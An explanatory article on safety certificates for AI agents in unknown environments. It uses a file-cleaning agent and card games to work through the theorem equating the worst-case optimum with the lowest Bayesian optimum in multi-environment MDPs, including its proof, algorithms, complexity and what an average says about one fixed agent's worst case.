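# Worst-case and prior-averaged safety guarantees for AI agents in unknown environments

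## Agents, unknown environments and safety certificates

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by acting, observing the result and acting again. Its developer often has to vouch for its safety without knowing where customers will run it. The two usual safety scores for such an agent are its weighted average safety over the situations it may face and its safety in the worst of them. Which of two agents is safer can depend on the score used, so it matters to the developer whether one score can replace the other.

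Suppose a company sells an agent that tidies file storage. The agent runs on a large language model and works through tool calls, commands such as "list this folder" or "delete this file". Several hundred customers will install it, and the company has seen none of their systems. Some of the agent's mistakes will be permanent. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, give the examples of a deleted database and a wired payment. They conclude that the quantity to bound is the probability that an agent ever makes an irreversible call before its task ends.

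Suppose the customers' systems are of three kinds, which differ only in whether they back up files every night, once a week, or never. Each kind is an *environment*, a complete description of how the world responds to the agent. The environment stays fixed during a run, and the agent is not told which one it is in. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, based on what it has observed so far. The safety goal is to end the run with no file permanently lost. The *value* of a policy in an environment is the probability that the policy meets this goal there.

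The company has two candidate agents. Agent A deletes whatever looks disposable and relies on the customer's backup to repair mistakes. Agent B copies each file to its own archive before deleting it. This protects against wrong deletions, but the copies sometimes fill a disk while somebody is saving work, so B occasionally loses a file even on well-run systems. The figures below are invented.

| | Nightly backup | Weekly backup | No backup | Average value | Worst-case value |
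|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | | |
| Agent A | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.800 | 0.9868 | 0.800 |
| Agent B | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.960 | 0.9695 | 0.960 |

The first row is a *prior*, a probability distribution over environments, set before the run. The company might base it on sales records, or guess. An agent's *average value* is the sum of its three values, each multiplied by the prior weight of its environment. A is safer on average, losing files in about 1.3% of runs against 3% for B. The *worst-case value* is the lowest of the three, and here B is much safer, because A loses files in one run out of five wherever there is no backup. The ranking by average value depends on the prior. If the share of customers without backups rose from 5% to 15%, with the other two kinds in the same proportion as before, B would have the higher average value too.

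### Markov decision processes with a hidden environment

The standard mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly when outcomes are partly random is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a list of states, a list of actions and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the current state and action are known, the earlier history doesn't help predict the next state.

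Baheri and Wei model a language-model agent this way. The full transcript of prompts, calls and replies can grow without limit, so they replace it with the answers to a few yes-or-no questions: whether the agent has write permission, whether it is inside a protected directory, and whether an irreversible call has gone through. Each combination of answers is a state. The actions are types of tool call, one of which hands control to a human and ends the run safely. The agent cannot leave a state in which harm has occurred. Baheri and Wei also assume that the system reacts to a command in the same way whoever issues it, which is reasonable for a file system but wrong for any counterpart that adapts to the particular agent.

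An ordinary MDP has one set of transition probabilities. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) extends this to a *multi-environment MDP*, a list of environments that share the same states and actions but each have their own transition probabilities. The agent sees the state at every step but not which environment it is in. The paper's example is a medical guideline for two populations of patients who respond differently to treatment and cannot be told apart by diagnosis. Doctors may adjust the treatment according to how a patient reacts, but the same guideline has to work well for both populations. *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin, 2026) describes a use closer to the file agent: a recommender system with one environment for each cluster of customers.

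Multi-environment MDPs are appealing partly because they are easier to analyse than related models. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), any part of the state may be hidden and may keep changing, and no algorithm can correctly answer every case of many natural questions about such models. In a multi-environment MDP, the only hidden information is which environment the agent is in, and this never changes. Several of those questions then become answerable, though not all become easy. Raskin and Sankur proved that finding one policy that reaches a required value in each of two environments is NP-hard, which rules out a fast general method unless P = NP.

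A multi-environment MDP also differs from a *robust MDP* because its environment is fixed, so the agent can learn from experience which environment it is in. Experience doesn't help in a robust MDP, where an adversary may pick new transition probabilities at every step.

Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, define both of the developer's scores in this model. Write V(π, e) for the value of policy π in environment e, and b(e) for the weight that the prior b puts on e. Then:

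- worst-case value of π = the minimum of V(π, e) over all environments e
- average value of π under b = the sum of b(e) × V(π, e) over all environments e

These are properties of one given policy. Two more numbers come from searching over every allowed policy. The *worst-case optimum* is the highest worst-case value that any allowed policy can reach, and the *Bayesian optimum* under b is the highest average value that any allowed policy can reach under b. (Strictly, these are limits: in some problems policies come as close to the optimum as one likes and none attains it.)

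A one-move example from Raskin's survey shows that randomizing can raise a policy's worst-case value without changing its average under a prior. Action *a* succeeds in environment 1 and fails in environment 2, and action *b* does the reverse. A policy that always plays *a* has a worst-case value of 0, while one that tosses a fair coin to choose between the actions has a worst-case value of 1/2, the highest possible. If each environment has a prior probability of 1/2, both policies average 1/2, so a developer who looks only at the average has no reason to prefer the coin.

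Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025) set no prior over environments in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*. In their example, experts on an endangered bird species disagree about how to model it, and each expert's model becomes an environment. A prior would express a preference for some experts over others, so they look for the policy with the best worst-case value instead.

### Learning the environment during a run

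Because the environment is fixed, observations accumulate as evidence about it. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each environment by the probability of the observation in that environment, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Bordais and Raskin illustrate this with a card game. A deck holds three cards. In environment 1, two are copies of card 1 and one is card 2. In environment 2, one is card 1 and two are copies of card 2. The player may draw repeatedly, with the same odds each time, and must finally guess which card is duplicated. The prior is 1/4 for environment 1 and 3/4 for environment 2. Suppose the first draw is card 2.

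- Environment 1: 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12
- Environment 2: 3/4 × 2/3 = 6/12

The products add up to 7/12, so the new weights are 1/7 and 6/7. If the first draw is card 1 instead, the products are 2/12 and 3/12, and the new weights are 2/5 and 3/5. Environment 2 is still more likely in that case, because one card favoring environment 1 is not enough to outweigh the prior.

With enough draws, the player can bring the probability of a correct guess as close to 1 as desired in both environments, but never to exactly 1, because a misleading run of cards is always possible. Drawing cards carries no risk, but the file agent can gather evidence safely only through harmless commands, such as listing a folder of old snapshots. If the only way to find out whether a backup exists is to delete something and try to restore it, the agent may cause harm before it learns that there is no backup.

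The definitions don't require an agent to carry out this calculation. Most commercial agents run a *learned policy*, which is produced by training a model such as a neural network and then operates with fixed weights. A language model that acts more cautiously after an odd error message is reacting to evidence, well or badly, and it has a value in each environment whether or not its reaction resembles Bayes' rule.

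### What a certificate contains

A *safety certificate* is a stated bound on the probability of harm, with the conditions under which it holds. It needs to give a buyer the bound, the set of environments it covers, the weighting over those environments if the bound is an average, and the confidence that the data were not misleading if the bound is based on test data.

*PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) gives an example of an averaged guarantee. Its method used 100 training environments to produce a policy with a guaranteed expected success rate of at least 77.6% in new environments, at a confidence of 0.99. The expected rate is an average over the environments that the process behind the training sample can generate, weighted by how often it generates them, so the guarantee doesn't determine the success rate in any single environment. The confidence of 0.99 means that, over repeated random draws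 of the training environments, the procedure would yield a false guarantee at most one time in a hundred.

Some certificates fall between an average and a worst case. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose a required value B. The certificate then guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that the probability of drawing a new environment where the policy's value is at least B is at least 1 − ε. In one example, an agent must take five steps along a track and may slip off at each step with probability p. Each p defines an environment, in which the agent's value is (1 − p)⁵, or about 0.90 when p is 0.02 and 0.59 when p is 0.1. The certificate in this example is based on 250 sampled slip probabilities, with 1,000 runs at each. It gives no lower bound on the policy's value in the remaining environments,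 which have total probability at most ε and could include ones where the agent always slips off.

Users may accept such a gap because full worst-case protection can reduce performance. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) describe a drone that can take a short route past obstacles in light wind, or a long detour that is safe even in strong wind. A policy built for the worst weather always takes the detour. Their method lets the user discard a chosen number of the worst sampled environments, which raises both the guaranteed performance and the stated risk of falling short of it.

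Someone other than the statistician has to decide how good the bound must be. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want a public authority to set the acceptable failure probability and the range of operating conditions before engineers test against them. They point to aviation, where the failure probability of a function as critical as flight control must not exceed one in a billion per hour. They found no comparable number in the EU AI Act, the US government's AI Risk Management Framework or the Council of Europe's AI convention.

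A safety bound can depend heavily on assumptions about deployment. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) examine tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with four milestones. The tester starts the agent ten times just before each milestone, and it fails all forty times. Their formula then limits how many tries at a milestone the agent may have in deployment if its chance of completing the whole task is to stay below 1 in 100, at 97.5% confidence. For the same test results, the limit is 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has already passed. Both limits also assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in deployment than from the tester's prepared starting points, which the test does not check.

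### Three sources of uncertainty

Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, in *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, separate three things that a decision-maker may not know, all of which apply to the file agent. The first is how chance will play out within an environment. Even with no backup, agent A gets through four runs out of five without a loss. The second is which environment on the list a customer has. The third is whether the customer's environment is on the list at all. The list might omit, for instance, a system whose backup gives no protection because every deletion is immediately copied to it. In their main experiment, 125 students played for money and would, on average, give up 8.4% of their expected winnings to avoid not knowing which listed model was right, and a further 5.3% to avoid the possibility that none was. These results are evidence of how people react to the uncertainties, but they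 don't settle how a developer should respond.

Confusing chance with a hidden feature of the environment can make risk estimates badly wrong. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example, with figures added here. A dangerous task has two steps, and when each step is tested separately on fresh systems, it succeeds 1 time in 100. If each success is independent luck, the agent completes both steps 1 time in 10,000. If instead 1 system in 100 has a flaw that makes every attempt succeed, and every attempt fails on the other 99, the separate tests give the same figures but the agent completes the task 1 time in 100. More runs on one customer's system will average out luck but not the flaw, because that system either has it or doesn't.

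Neither of the developer's scores accounts for environments missing from the list, because the average gives them no weight and the minimum is taken only over listed environments. Adding environments is at least safe for the worst-case score, since it can lower a policy's worst-case value but never raise it. The same asymmetry applies to the possible results of a tool call in Baheri and Wei's work, where listing too many only loosens the bound, but omitting one that can occur breaks the guarantee.

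For a fixed list of environments, the average score is often easier to estimate than the worst-case score. A developer can estimate the average by running the agent on a sample of environments, but estimating the worst case requires some assurance that the sample includes the worst environment. Bordais and Raskin proved that in a multi-environment MDP with long-run goals, the worst-case optimum equals the lowest Bayesian optimum over all priors. Does this equality allow a developer who owes customers a worst-case guarantee to certify an agent by averaging?

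## The theorem equating the worst case with the lowest Bayesian optimum

The equality compares the best results that any allowed policy can reach, so the developer's own agent does not appear in it. Its direct use is in design. Someone who wants the policy with the best worst-case value can look for it by solving averaging problems, for which good methods exist. With V for a policy's value and b for a prior's weights, as before, the theorem is:

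sup over π of min over e of V(π, e) = inf over b of sup over π of Σₑ b(e) × V(π, e)

"Sup" means the highest value, or the limit the values approach if there is no highest. "Inf" is its counterpart for the lowest value. The left side is the worst-case optimum. The right side is the lowest Bayesian optimum over all priors, and a prior that attains it is called *least favourable*.

The two sides differ in who commits first. On the left, the developer picks a policy and then faces the worst environment for that policy. On the right, someone announces a prior and the developer responds with the best policy for it. By the theorem, knowing the prior first gives the developer no advantage when the prior is least favourable.

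In Raskin's one-move problem, the best action under a given prior is the one that suits the likelier environment, and it succeeds with that environment's probability. This probability is lowest under an even prior, where it is 1/2, the same as the coin toss's worst-case probability of success.

John von Neumann proved the ancestor of this result in 1928. In his setting, two players each have finitely many moves, and one player's gain is the other's loss. If both may randomize, neither loses anything by announcing a strategy first. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald treated statistical inference as a game of this kind. The statistician picks a decision rule, an imaginary opponent picks the true state of the world, and a randomized choice by the opponent is simply a prior. The opponent's best choice is the least favourable prior. (Whether anyone should plan against such an opponent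 is a separate question, which the equality doesn't settle.)

An agent that can act forever has infinitely many policies, so proving the equality for it requires a more general theorem than von Neumann's original one. Bovy and colleagues proved a version for agents that act for a limited number of steps, or whose rewards count for less the later they arrive. Bordais and Raskin proved the equality for long-run goals with no time limit (Theorem 11 in their ICALP 2026 paper, Theorem 7 in the preprint).

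The long-run goals in the theorem are *parity* goals. The designer labels every state with a whole number, and a run succeeds if the highest label that occurs infinitely often is even. For the file agent, the designer could give label 1 to the state "a file is permanently lost" and label 2 to all the others. The agent can never leave the lost-file state, so a run that enters it has only 1s from then on and fails. Any other run has only 2s and succeeds. Other labelings express goals such as reaching a target or returning to a charging station again and again.

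### The card game with one draw

Both sides of the equality are easy to calculate in a version of the card game where the player sees one card and must then guess. With the original decks, the chance of drawing card 1 is 2/3 in environment 1 and 1/3 in environment 2. A player who guesses the card just seen is right with probability 2/3 in both environments, so this policy's worst-case value is 2/3. The Bayesian optimum is also 2/3 for every prior that gives environment 1 a weight between 1/3 and 2/3. Outside that range the optimum is higher, because the prior is strong enough that the player does better by ignoring the card. Both sides of the equality are therefore 2/3, and every prior in that range is least favourable.

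Bordais and Raskin also consider unequal decks. In environment 1 the deck holds three copies of card 1 and two of card 2, so the chance of drawing card 1 is 3/5. In environment 2 it holds one copy of card 1 and three of card 2, so the chance is 1/4. The player must name the more common card. The player has four deterministic policies, and the last column of the table gives their average values when environment 1 has prior weight b.

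| Policy | Value in environment 1 | Value in environment 2 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess card 1 | 1 | 0 | b |
| Always guess card 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 − b |
| Guess the card seen | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.15b |
| Guess the other card | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.15b |

To find the Bayesian optimum, take the two possible draws separately. If the player sees card 1, guessing card 1 adds 0.6b to the probability of success and guessing card 2 adds 0.25(1 − b). If the player sees card 2, the two guesses add 0.4b and 0.75(1 − b). The best policy takes the larger amount each time:

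Bayesian optimum = max(0.6b, 0.25(1 − b)) + max(0.4b, 0.75(1 − b))

When b is below 5/17 (about 0.29), it is best to guess card 2 whatever the draw, and the optimum is 1 − b. From there up to b = 15/23 (about 0.652), it is best to guess the card seen, and the optimum keeps falling, though more slowly, as 0.75 − 0.15b. Beyond 15/23 it is best always to guess card 1, and the optimum rises again as b. The lowest point is at b = 15/23, where the optimum is also 15/23. (Bordais and Raskin give 2/3 at b = 5/9, which is the Bayesian optimum at that prior but not the minimum.)

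By the theorem, some policy should come as close as desired to 15/23 in both environments. None of the four in the table does. Guessing the card seen has a value of only 0.6 in environment 1, and always guessing card 1 has a value of 0 in environment 2. But a player can combine them, using the first with probability 20/23 and the second with probability 3/23:

- Environment 1: 20/23 × 0.6 + 3/23 × 1 = 15/23
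- Environment 2: 20/23 × 0.75 + 3/23 × 0 = 15/23

This player guesses card 1 after seeing card 1. After seeing card 2, the player guesses card 1 with probability 3/23 (about 13%) and card 2 otherwise.

Under the least favourable prior, the policy of guessing the card seen, the policy of always guessing card 1, and every mixture of the two have the same average, 15/23. All of them are Bayes-optimal for that prior, but their worst-case values range from 0 to 15/23. So a policy that is optimal for the least favourable prior doesn't necessarily have the best worst-case value.

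A least favourable prior can put all its weight on one environment. Suppose the company can use only agents A and B, or a random choice between them. B's lowest value is 0.960, on systems without backup, where A's value is 0.800. A prior that puts all its weight on "no backup" therefore gives a Bayesian optimum of 0.960. No prior gives a lower one, since B averages at least 0.960 under every prior. The company reaches the worst-case optimum by always using B, and randomizing would lower its guarantee.

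### The half of the proof that needs no assumptions

In the proof, W is the worst-case optimum and B(b) is the Bayesian optimum under the prior b. We want to show that W equals the lowest B(b).

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. The smallest of several numbers is never larger than a weighted average of them, so for any policy π and any prior b, the worst-case value of π is at most its average value under b, which is at most B(b). This holds for every policy, so W ≤ B(b). Because b can be any prior, W is no larger than the lowest B(b).

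This argument works for infinitely many environments and for any restriction on the allowed policies. It also gives a simple way to check an answer, because the Bayesian optimum under any prior is an upper bound on W and the worst-case value of any allowed policy is a lower bound. In the unequal card game, the prior 15/23 gives an upper bound of 15/23 and the randomizing player gives a lower bound of 15/23. These bounds show that W is 15/23 without using the theorem.

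The other direction is harder, because it has to rule out a gap between the best floor and the lowest ceiling.

### Minimax over mixed policies

Bordais and Raskin first enlarge the set of policies to include *mixed policies*. Each one draws a policy at random before the run starts and follows it to the end. Its value in an environment is the average of the values of the policies it might draw, weighted by their probabilities. This holds because a value is a probability. It would also hold for expected reward, but not for a score such as the spread of outcomes.

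The paper cites von Neumann's theorem and Maurice Sion's 1958 generalization for this step. A short geometric proof also works when the list of environments is finite. With n environments, each policy corresponds to a point whose n coordinates are its values in those environments. The four card policies become the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.75) and (0.4, 0.25) in the plane. Mixed policies fill in everything between these points, so together they form a convex set C, which means that C contains the line segment between any two of its points.

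Let M be the worst-case optimum over mixed policies, and let t be any number above M. Let T be the set of all points whose coordinates are all at least t. T is convex, as C is. The two sets don't overlap, because a mixed policy corresponding to a point in both would have a worst-case value above M.

In a finite-dimensional space, a flat boundary can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap. So there are weights, not all zero, such that the weighted sum of the coordinates is never larger at a point of C than at a point of T. None of the weights can be negative, because T contains points with arbitrarily large coordinates, and a negative weight would make the weighted sum in T arbitrarily low. Dividing the weights by their total therefore turns them into a prior.

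The point with every coordinate equal to t belongs to T, and its weighted sum under this prior is t. So every mixed policy averages at most t under this prior, and the Bayesian optimum for this prior is at most t. Because t can be as close to M as desired, the lowest Bayesian optimum is at most M.

The easy half of the proof also applies to mixed policies, so M is at most their lowest Bayesian optimum. Mixing cannot raise a Bayesian optimum, because a mixed policy's average value is an average of the values of the policies in the draw, and at least one of those policies does as well or better. So M equals the lowest B(b). In the unequal card game, the boundary is the straight line through (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.75), the two policies that the best player combines. The line's weights are 15/23 and 8/23.

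The step that separates the two sets with a boundary relies on the list of environments being finite. With an infinite list, the equality can fail. For example, an agent might have to stop at some point, with environment number k punishing every stop before step k. Under any prior, a late enough stop does well on average, but every policy's value falls towards 0 further along the list. The set of policies may still be infinite.

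### From a mixed policy to one that randomizes as it acts

The theorem covers policies that may randomize at each step but make no secret draw before the run. It remains to show that such a draw gives no advantage, so that M = W.

A mixed policy draws policy πᵢ with probability τᵢ. After a given history of states and actions, the probability that πᵢ is the policy in use is τᵢ times the probability that πᵢ would have chosen those actions at those points, rescaled so that the probabilities for all the policies add up to 1. The replacement policy uses these probabilities as weights. At each step, it chooses each action with the weighted average of the probabilities that the policies πᵢ give to it.

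Suppose, for example, that there are two steps and two actions, *a* and *b*, and that a mixed policy is equally likely to draw "always play *a*" or "toss a fair coin at every step". The replacement plays *a* first with probability 3/4. If it plays *a*, the weights on the two policies become 2/3 and 1/3, because the first policy was twice as likely to produce that action, and the replacement plays *a* again with probability 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. If it plays *b*, all the weight moves to the coin-tossing policy, because only that policy could have produced *b*, and the next action is *a* with probability 1/2. The replacement therefore plays *a* twice with probability 3/4 × 5/6 = 5/8, which matches the mixed policy's probability of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8.

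The agent has to be able to do this without knowing its environment, and it can, because the weights are the same in every environment. The probability of a history under policy πᵢ is the product of the probabilities with which πᵢ chooses the actions and the probabilities with which the environment produces the next states. The environment's probabilities are the same for every policy in the draw, so they cancel when the weights are rescaled.

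In their preprint, Bordais and Raskin then show step by step that, in each environment, every finite history has the same probability under the mixed policy and its replacement. These probabilities determine the probability of every event in an infinite run, including the event that the run meets its goal. The two policies therefore have the same value in every environment and the same worst-case value, so M = W, which completes the proof.

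This last step requires that the agent can randomize and that it remembers its whole history of states and actions, including its own random choices of action. The replacement must also be an allowed policy, which is not guaranteed for learned policies. Finally, the cancellation requires environments that respond only to the agent's actions, not to which policy produced them.

Harold Kuhn proved the general result about replacing mixed strategies in 1953, and Bovy and colleagues use his theorem for this step. Their proof would work for any goal with a well-defined probability of success, not just parity goals, but the algorithms for long-run goals do use the parity form.

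### Two linear programs

If there are only finitely many policies to consider, standard software can find the worst-case optimum. A *linear program* is a problem of minimizing or maximizing a sum under constraints that are also sums, and fast solvers for it have existed for decades. Bovy and colleagues use a pair of them. For the unequal card game, the first finds the least favourable prior by looking for the smallest v, with b between 0 and 1, such that no policy averages more than v:

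- b ≤ v
- 1 − b ≤ v
- 0.75 − 0.15b ≤ v
- 0.25 + 0.15b ≤ v

The second finds the mixed policy. Let y₁ to y₄ be the probabilities of drawing the four policies, in the order of the table. They cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The task is to find the largest v that the mixture reaches in both environments:

- Environment 1: y₁ + 0.6y₃ + 0.4y₄ ≥ v
- Environment 2: y₂ + 0.75y₃ + 0.25y₄ ≥ v

The first program gives b = 15/23 and v = 15/23. The second gives y₁ = 3/23, y₃ = 20/23 and the same v. The two programs always give the same v because of duality, which is the theorem's equality in finite form. A designer needs the second program because the first yields a prior, and several policies with very different worst-case values may be optimal for that prior.

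For agents that act more than once, the difficulty is the number of policies. With two actions and two possible observations, there are 2 non-random policies for one step, 8 for two steps, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five. The solver can discard any policy that another matches or beats in every environment, such as guessing the other card instead of the one seen, but many usually remain.

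Bovy and colleagues therefore build up the list of policies gradually, with an algorithm called AB-HSVI. It starts with policies that repeat one action forever. In each round, the first linear program finds the worst prior for the policies collected so far. The algorithm then searches for policies that do better under that prior and adds them to the list. It also keeps an upper bound on the Bayesian optimum, and stops when this bound is close enough to the best result the collected policies achieve under the current worst prior.

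Their model is more general than the multi-environment MDP, because the agent may see only part of the state. It also scores a policy by expected reward. If one environment's expert uses larger numbers for rewards than the others do, that environment can distort the search for the worst case. Bovy and colleagues therefore require all the experts to use a common scale. This requirement is unnecessary when a policy is scored by its probability of meeting a safety goal, because probabilities always lie between 0 and 1.

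### A grid of priors for long-run goals

With no time limit, a complete list of plans is out of reach. Bordais and Raskin instead calculate the Bayesian optimum for many priors and take the lowest result. This works because the Bayesian optimum cannot change abruptly from one prior to the next. A policy's values all lie between 0 and 1, so moving 0.01 of prior weight from one environment to another changes the policy's average by at most 0.01. The same limit then holds for the best average. In general:

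|B(b) − B(b′)| ≤ ½ × Σₑ |b(e) − b′(e)|

Mathematicians call a function with this property 1-Lipschitz. Such a function is continuous, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set attains its minimum, so a least favourable prior always exists when the list of environments is finite. A best policy may not exist, as in the card game with unlimited draws.

The Lipschitz property also determines how fine the grid must be. For k environments and a total error of ε, Bordais and Raskin use weights that are multiples of 1/(k × 2ᴺ⁺¹), where N is log₂(1/ε) rounded up. Every prior is then close enough to a grid point that their Bayesian optima differ by at most ε/2. The remaining ε/2 allows for error in computing the optimum at each grid point. With ε = 0.01, the grid has 513 priors for two environments, 296,065 for three, and about 113 billion for five.

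The calculation at a single prior relies on how evidence accumulates. In the original card-deck example with repeated draws, if environment 1 is the true one, each draw halves the odds of environment 2 with probability 2/3 and doubles them with probability 1/3. A typical run of 30 draws has 20 halvings and 10 doublings, which together divide the odds by about 1,000. Bordais and Raskin proved a general version of this for informative moves, meaning moves whose possible results have different probabilities in different environments. Whatever the policy, after enough informative moves it is almost certain that the weight of at least one environment has at some point fallen close to zero.

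The algorithm follows the updated weights through each possible result of an informative move. When an environment's weight becomes small enough, the algorithm removes that environment and transfers its weight to another. By the Lipschitz property, this changes the answer by at most the weight transferred. The algorithm continues with the remaining environments until only one is left. The problem is then an ordinary MDP, for which fast exact methods exist.

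This method also works for some problems in which the hidden part of the state changes during a run. Once an agent knows the full state, it must always be able to keep track of it from its actions and observations, and the goal must depend only on what the agent can observe. For example, an agent could keep track of a backup that switches off when the disk is visibly full, but not one that switches off at random, unseen. Rewriting such a problem as a multi-environment MDP can make it exponentially larger.

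### How hard the calculation is

Bordais and Raskin measure difficulty by how much memory a computer needs. They ask whether the worst-case optimum is at least α or at most α − ε, and accept either answer if it lies in between. Their method needs memory that grows at most exponentially with the size of the problem description, which puts the question in the class EXPSPACE. The previous method needed doubly exponential memory. The improvement comes from the equality, which lets the computer work through the grid one prior at a time and reuse the same memory.

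The bound improves to PSPACE, meaning that memory grows only polynomially, if probabilities in the description are written in unary. Unary notation represents a number by that many marks, so 1,000 takes a thousand marks instead of four digits. The very small probabilities that make the problem hard therefore need very long descriptions. Both classes allow running times far too long to be practical.

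With two environments, the designer can avoid the grid. As b goes from 0 to 1, the Bayesian optimum falls to its lowest level and then rises, possibly with a flat stretch at the bottom, as it did in both card games. A search can therefore compare a few points, discard a third of the interval and repeat. For a precision of 0.01, this takes at most 43 evaluations, although each must be much more precise than on the grid.

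The same search shows that the Bayesian optimum can also be hard to compute. Raskin and Sankur's hardness result for two environments also covers approximating the worst-case optimum. If a fast general method existed for the Bayesian optimum under a single prior, running it a few dozen times within the search would quickly find the worst-case optimum too. So unless P = NP, no such method exists, even with two environments and probabilities written in unary. Raskin lists as an open question whether any algorithm can always decide exactly if either optimum reaches a given threshold.

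If a prior gives every environment some weight, the Bayesian optimum is 1 exactly when the worst-case optimum is 1. A designer who only wants to know whether near-certain success is possible in every environment can therefore use any such prior, without searching over priors. For a fixed number of environments, this question can be answered in polynomial time.

### Computing time in the RockSample tests

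Bovy and colleagues timed their algorithm on RockSample, a standard test problem for planning with incomplete information. A robot moves around a square grid containing several rocks. It knows where the rocks are but not which are good and which are bad. It gains 10 points for sampling a good rock, which then turns bad, and loses 10 for sampling a bad one. It can also check a rock from a distance, and how reliable the check is depends on how far away the rock is. In this version the robot knows how many rocks are good, so each possible set of good rocks is one environment.

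The table shows results for a 3 × 3 grid with one good rock. The second column gives the total time to solve each environment separately, as if the robot knew which rock was good. The last column gives the lowest reward when a policy that is optimal for one environment runs in another.

| Instance | Separate solutions, total time | Worst-case solution, time | Ratio | Worst-case reward | Lowest reward after assuming the wrong environment |
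|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS3,1,2 (two environments) | 19.67 s | 41.68 s | 2.11 | 15.55 | −1.35 |
| RS3,1,3 (three environments) | 43.82 s | 774.99 s | 17.68 | 14.17 | −0.88 |
| RS3,1,4 (four environments) | 43.65 s | 2,840.85 s | 65.09 | 14.37 | −1.35 |

The ratio rises from about 2 to 65 as the number of environments goes from two to four. It partly reflects the use of the worst case instead of an average, but it also includes the extra planning needed to find out which rock is good, which the robot already knows in the separate problems. With two environments, the ratio was 2.15, 4.84 and 2.50 for grids with sides of 4, 5 and 6, so it did not rise steadily with grid size.

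Spending that time gives the designer a policy that earns at least 14 points in every environment. A robot that knew from the start which rock was good would earn about 16 to 18 points. The policies that assumed the wrong environment lost points on average, because they went straight to a bad rock without checking it.

The algorithm's running time also depends on where the evidence is. On a 4 × 4 grid with two rocks, it took 131 seconds when the rocks were next to the robot's starting point and 1,589 seconds when they were in distant corners. Both problems had two environments and the same number of states.

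With five environments on the 3 × 3 grid, the algorithm did not finish within the one-hour time limit. By then it had found a mixture of policies that guarantees a reward of 10.94 in every environment, and its upper bound at the current worst prior was 16.10. By the easy half of the proof, no policy can guarantee more than this upper bound, so the worst-case optimum lies between 10.94 and 16.10. The designer could already use the mixture, and its guarantee would hold.

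## What an average over environments proves about one fixed agent

A developer with a finished agent has no policy left to choose. The agent already has a value in every environment, and the open question is how low the lowest of them is. Three true statements about averages seem to bear on it:

- For one policy, the lowest average value over all priors equals the policy's worst-case value.
- Over all allowed policies, the lowest Bayesian optimum equals the worst-case optimum. This is the theorem.
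- For one policy and one prior, the average value is never below the worst-case value.

The equality is trivial for a single policy, because no weighted average is lower than the smallest number in it, and a prior with all its weight on the policy's worst environment gives exactly that number. This is true of any policy, including a neural network that nobody understands. The equality doesn't make testing easier, because the developer has to find the worst environment to find the prior with the lowest average. Agent A's lowest average is 0.800, under the prior that no customer has a backup, and the company can learn this only by finding out how A performs on systems without backups.

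The theorem is about the best that any policy can do. For the company's two agents, both sides of the equality are 0.960, even if the company ships A, whose worst-case value is 0.800. Testing the agent under the least favourable prior doesn't establish its worst-case value either, because a policy can be optimal for that prior and still have a worst-case value of 0, as always guessing card 1 does in the unequal card game.

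A developer usually has an agent's average safety under one prior, which can overestimate its worst-case safety but never underestimate it. The average can therefore disprove a worst-case claim, since an agent that averages 95% under some prior cannot be 96% safe in every environment. But a high average doesn't prove that an agent is safe in every environment. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) makes the same point about training, where a model with the lowest possible average loss may still do badly on some subpopulations.

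### How bad one environment can be

An average does put some limit on the failures in each environment. Let f(e) be the agent's failure probability in environment e, which is 1 minus its value there, and suppose that its average failure probability is at most ε. The average is a sum of terms b(e) × f(e), none of them negative, so no single term can exceed ε. Dividing by the weight gives:

f(e) ≤ ε / b(e)

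An agent whose failure rate averages 0.1% over 100 equally weighted environments may fail up to 10% of the time in one of them. The average alone cannot give a tighter bound, because an agent that fails 10% of the time in one environment and never in the other 99 has exactly that average. With 1,000 environments, the agent could have the same average and fail every time in one.

The bound is close for file agent A and very loose for file agent B. A's average failure rate is 1.32%, so on systems without backups, which have weight 0.05, it could fail up to 26.4% of the time. Its true failure rate there is 20%. B's average failure rate is 3.05%, which gives a bound of 61%, but its true rate is 4%. A company that used these bounds to choose an agent for customers without backups would pick A, even though B fails less often on their systems.

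Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes a published test in which a model had a low failure rate on average but a high one on a single prompt. Anthropic sampled five responses from its Claude 2 model to each of 328 prompts. On four prompts, or 1.2%, the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. On one of these, it went wrong in about half of its responses.

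By the same reasoning, the environments where the agent fails with probability t or more have a total weight of at most ε/t. With 100 equally weighted environments and an average failure rate of 0.1%, at most one can have a failure rate of 10% or more, and at most ten can have a rate of 1% or more. Schnitzer and colleagues bound this weight directly by running one fixed policy in sampled environments that they kept out of its training. Their bound doesn't depend on how the policy was produced, so it also covers learned policies.

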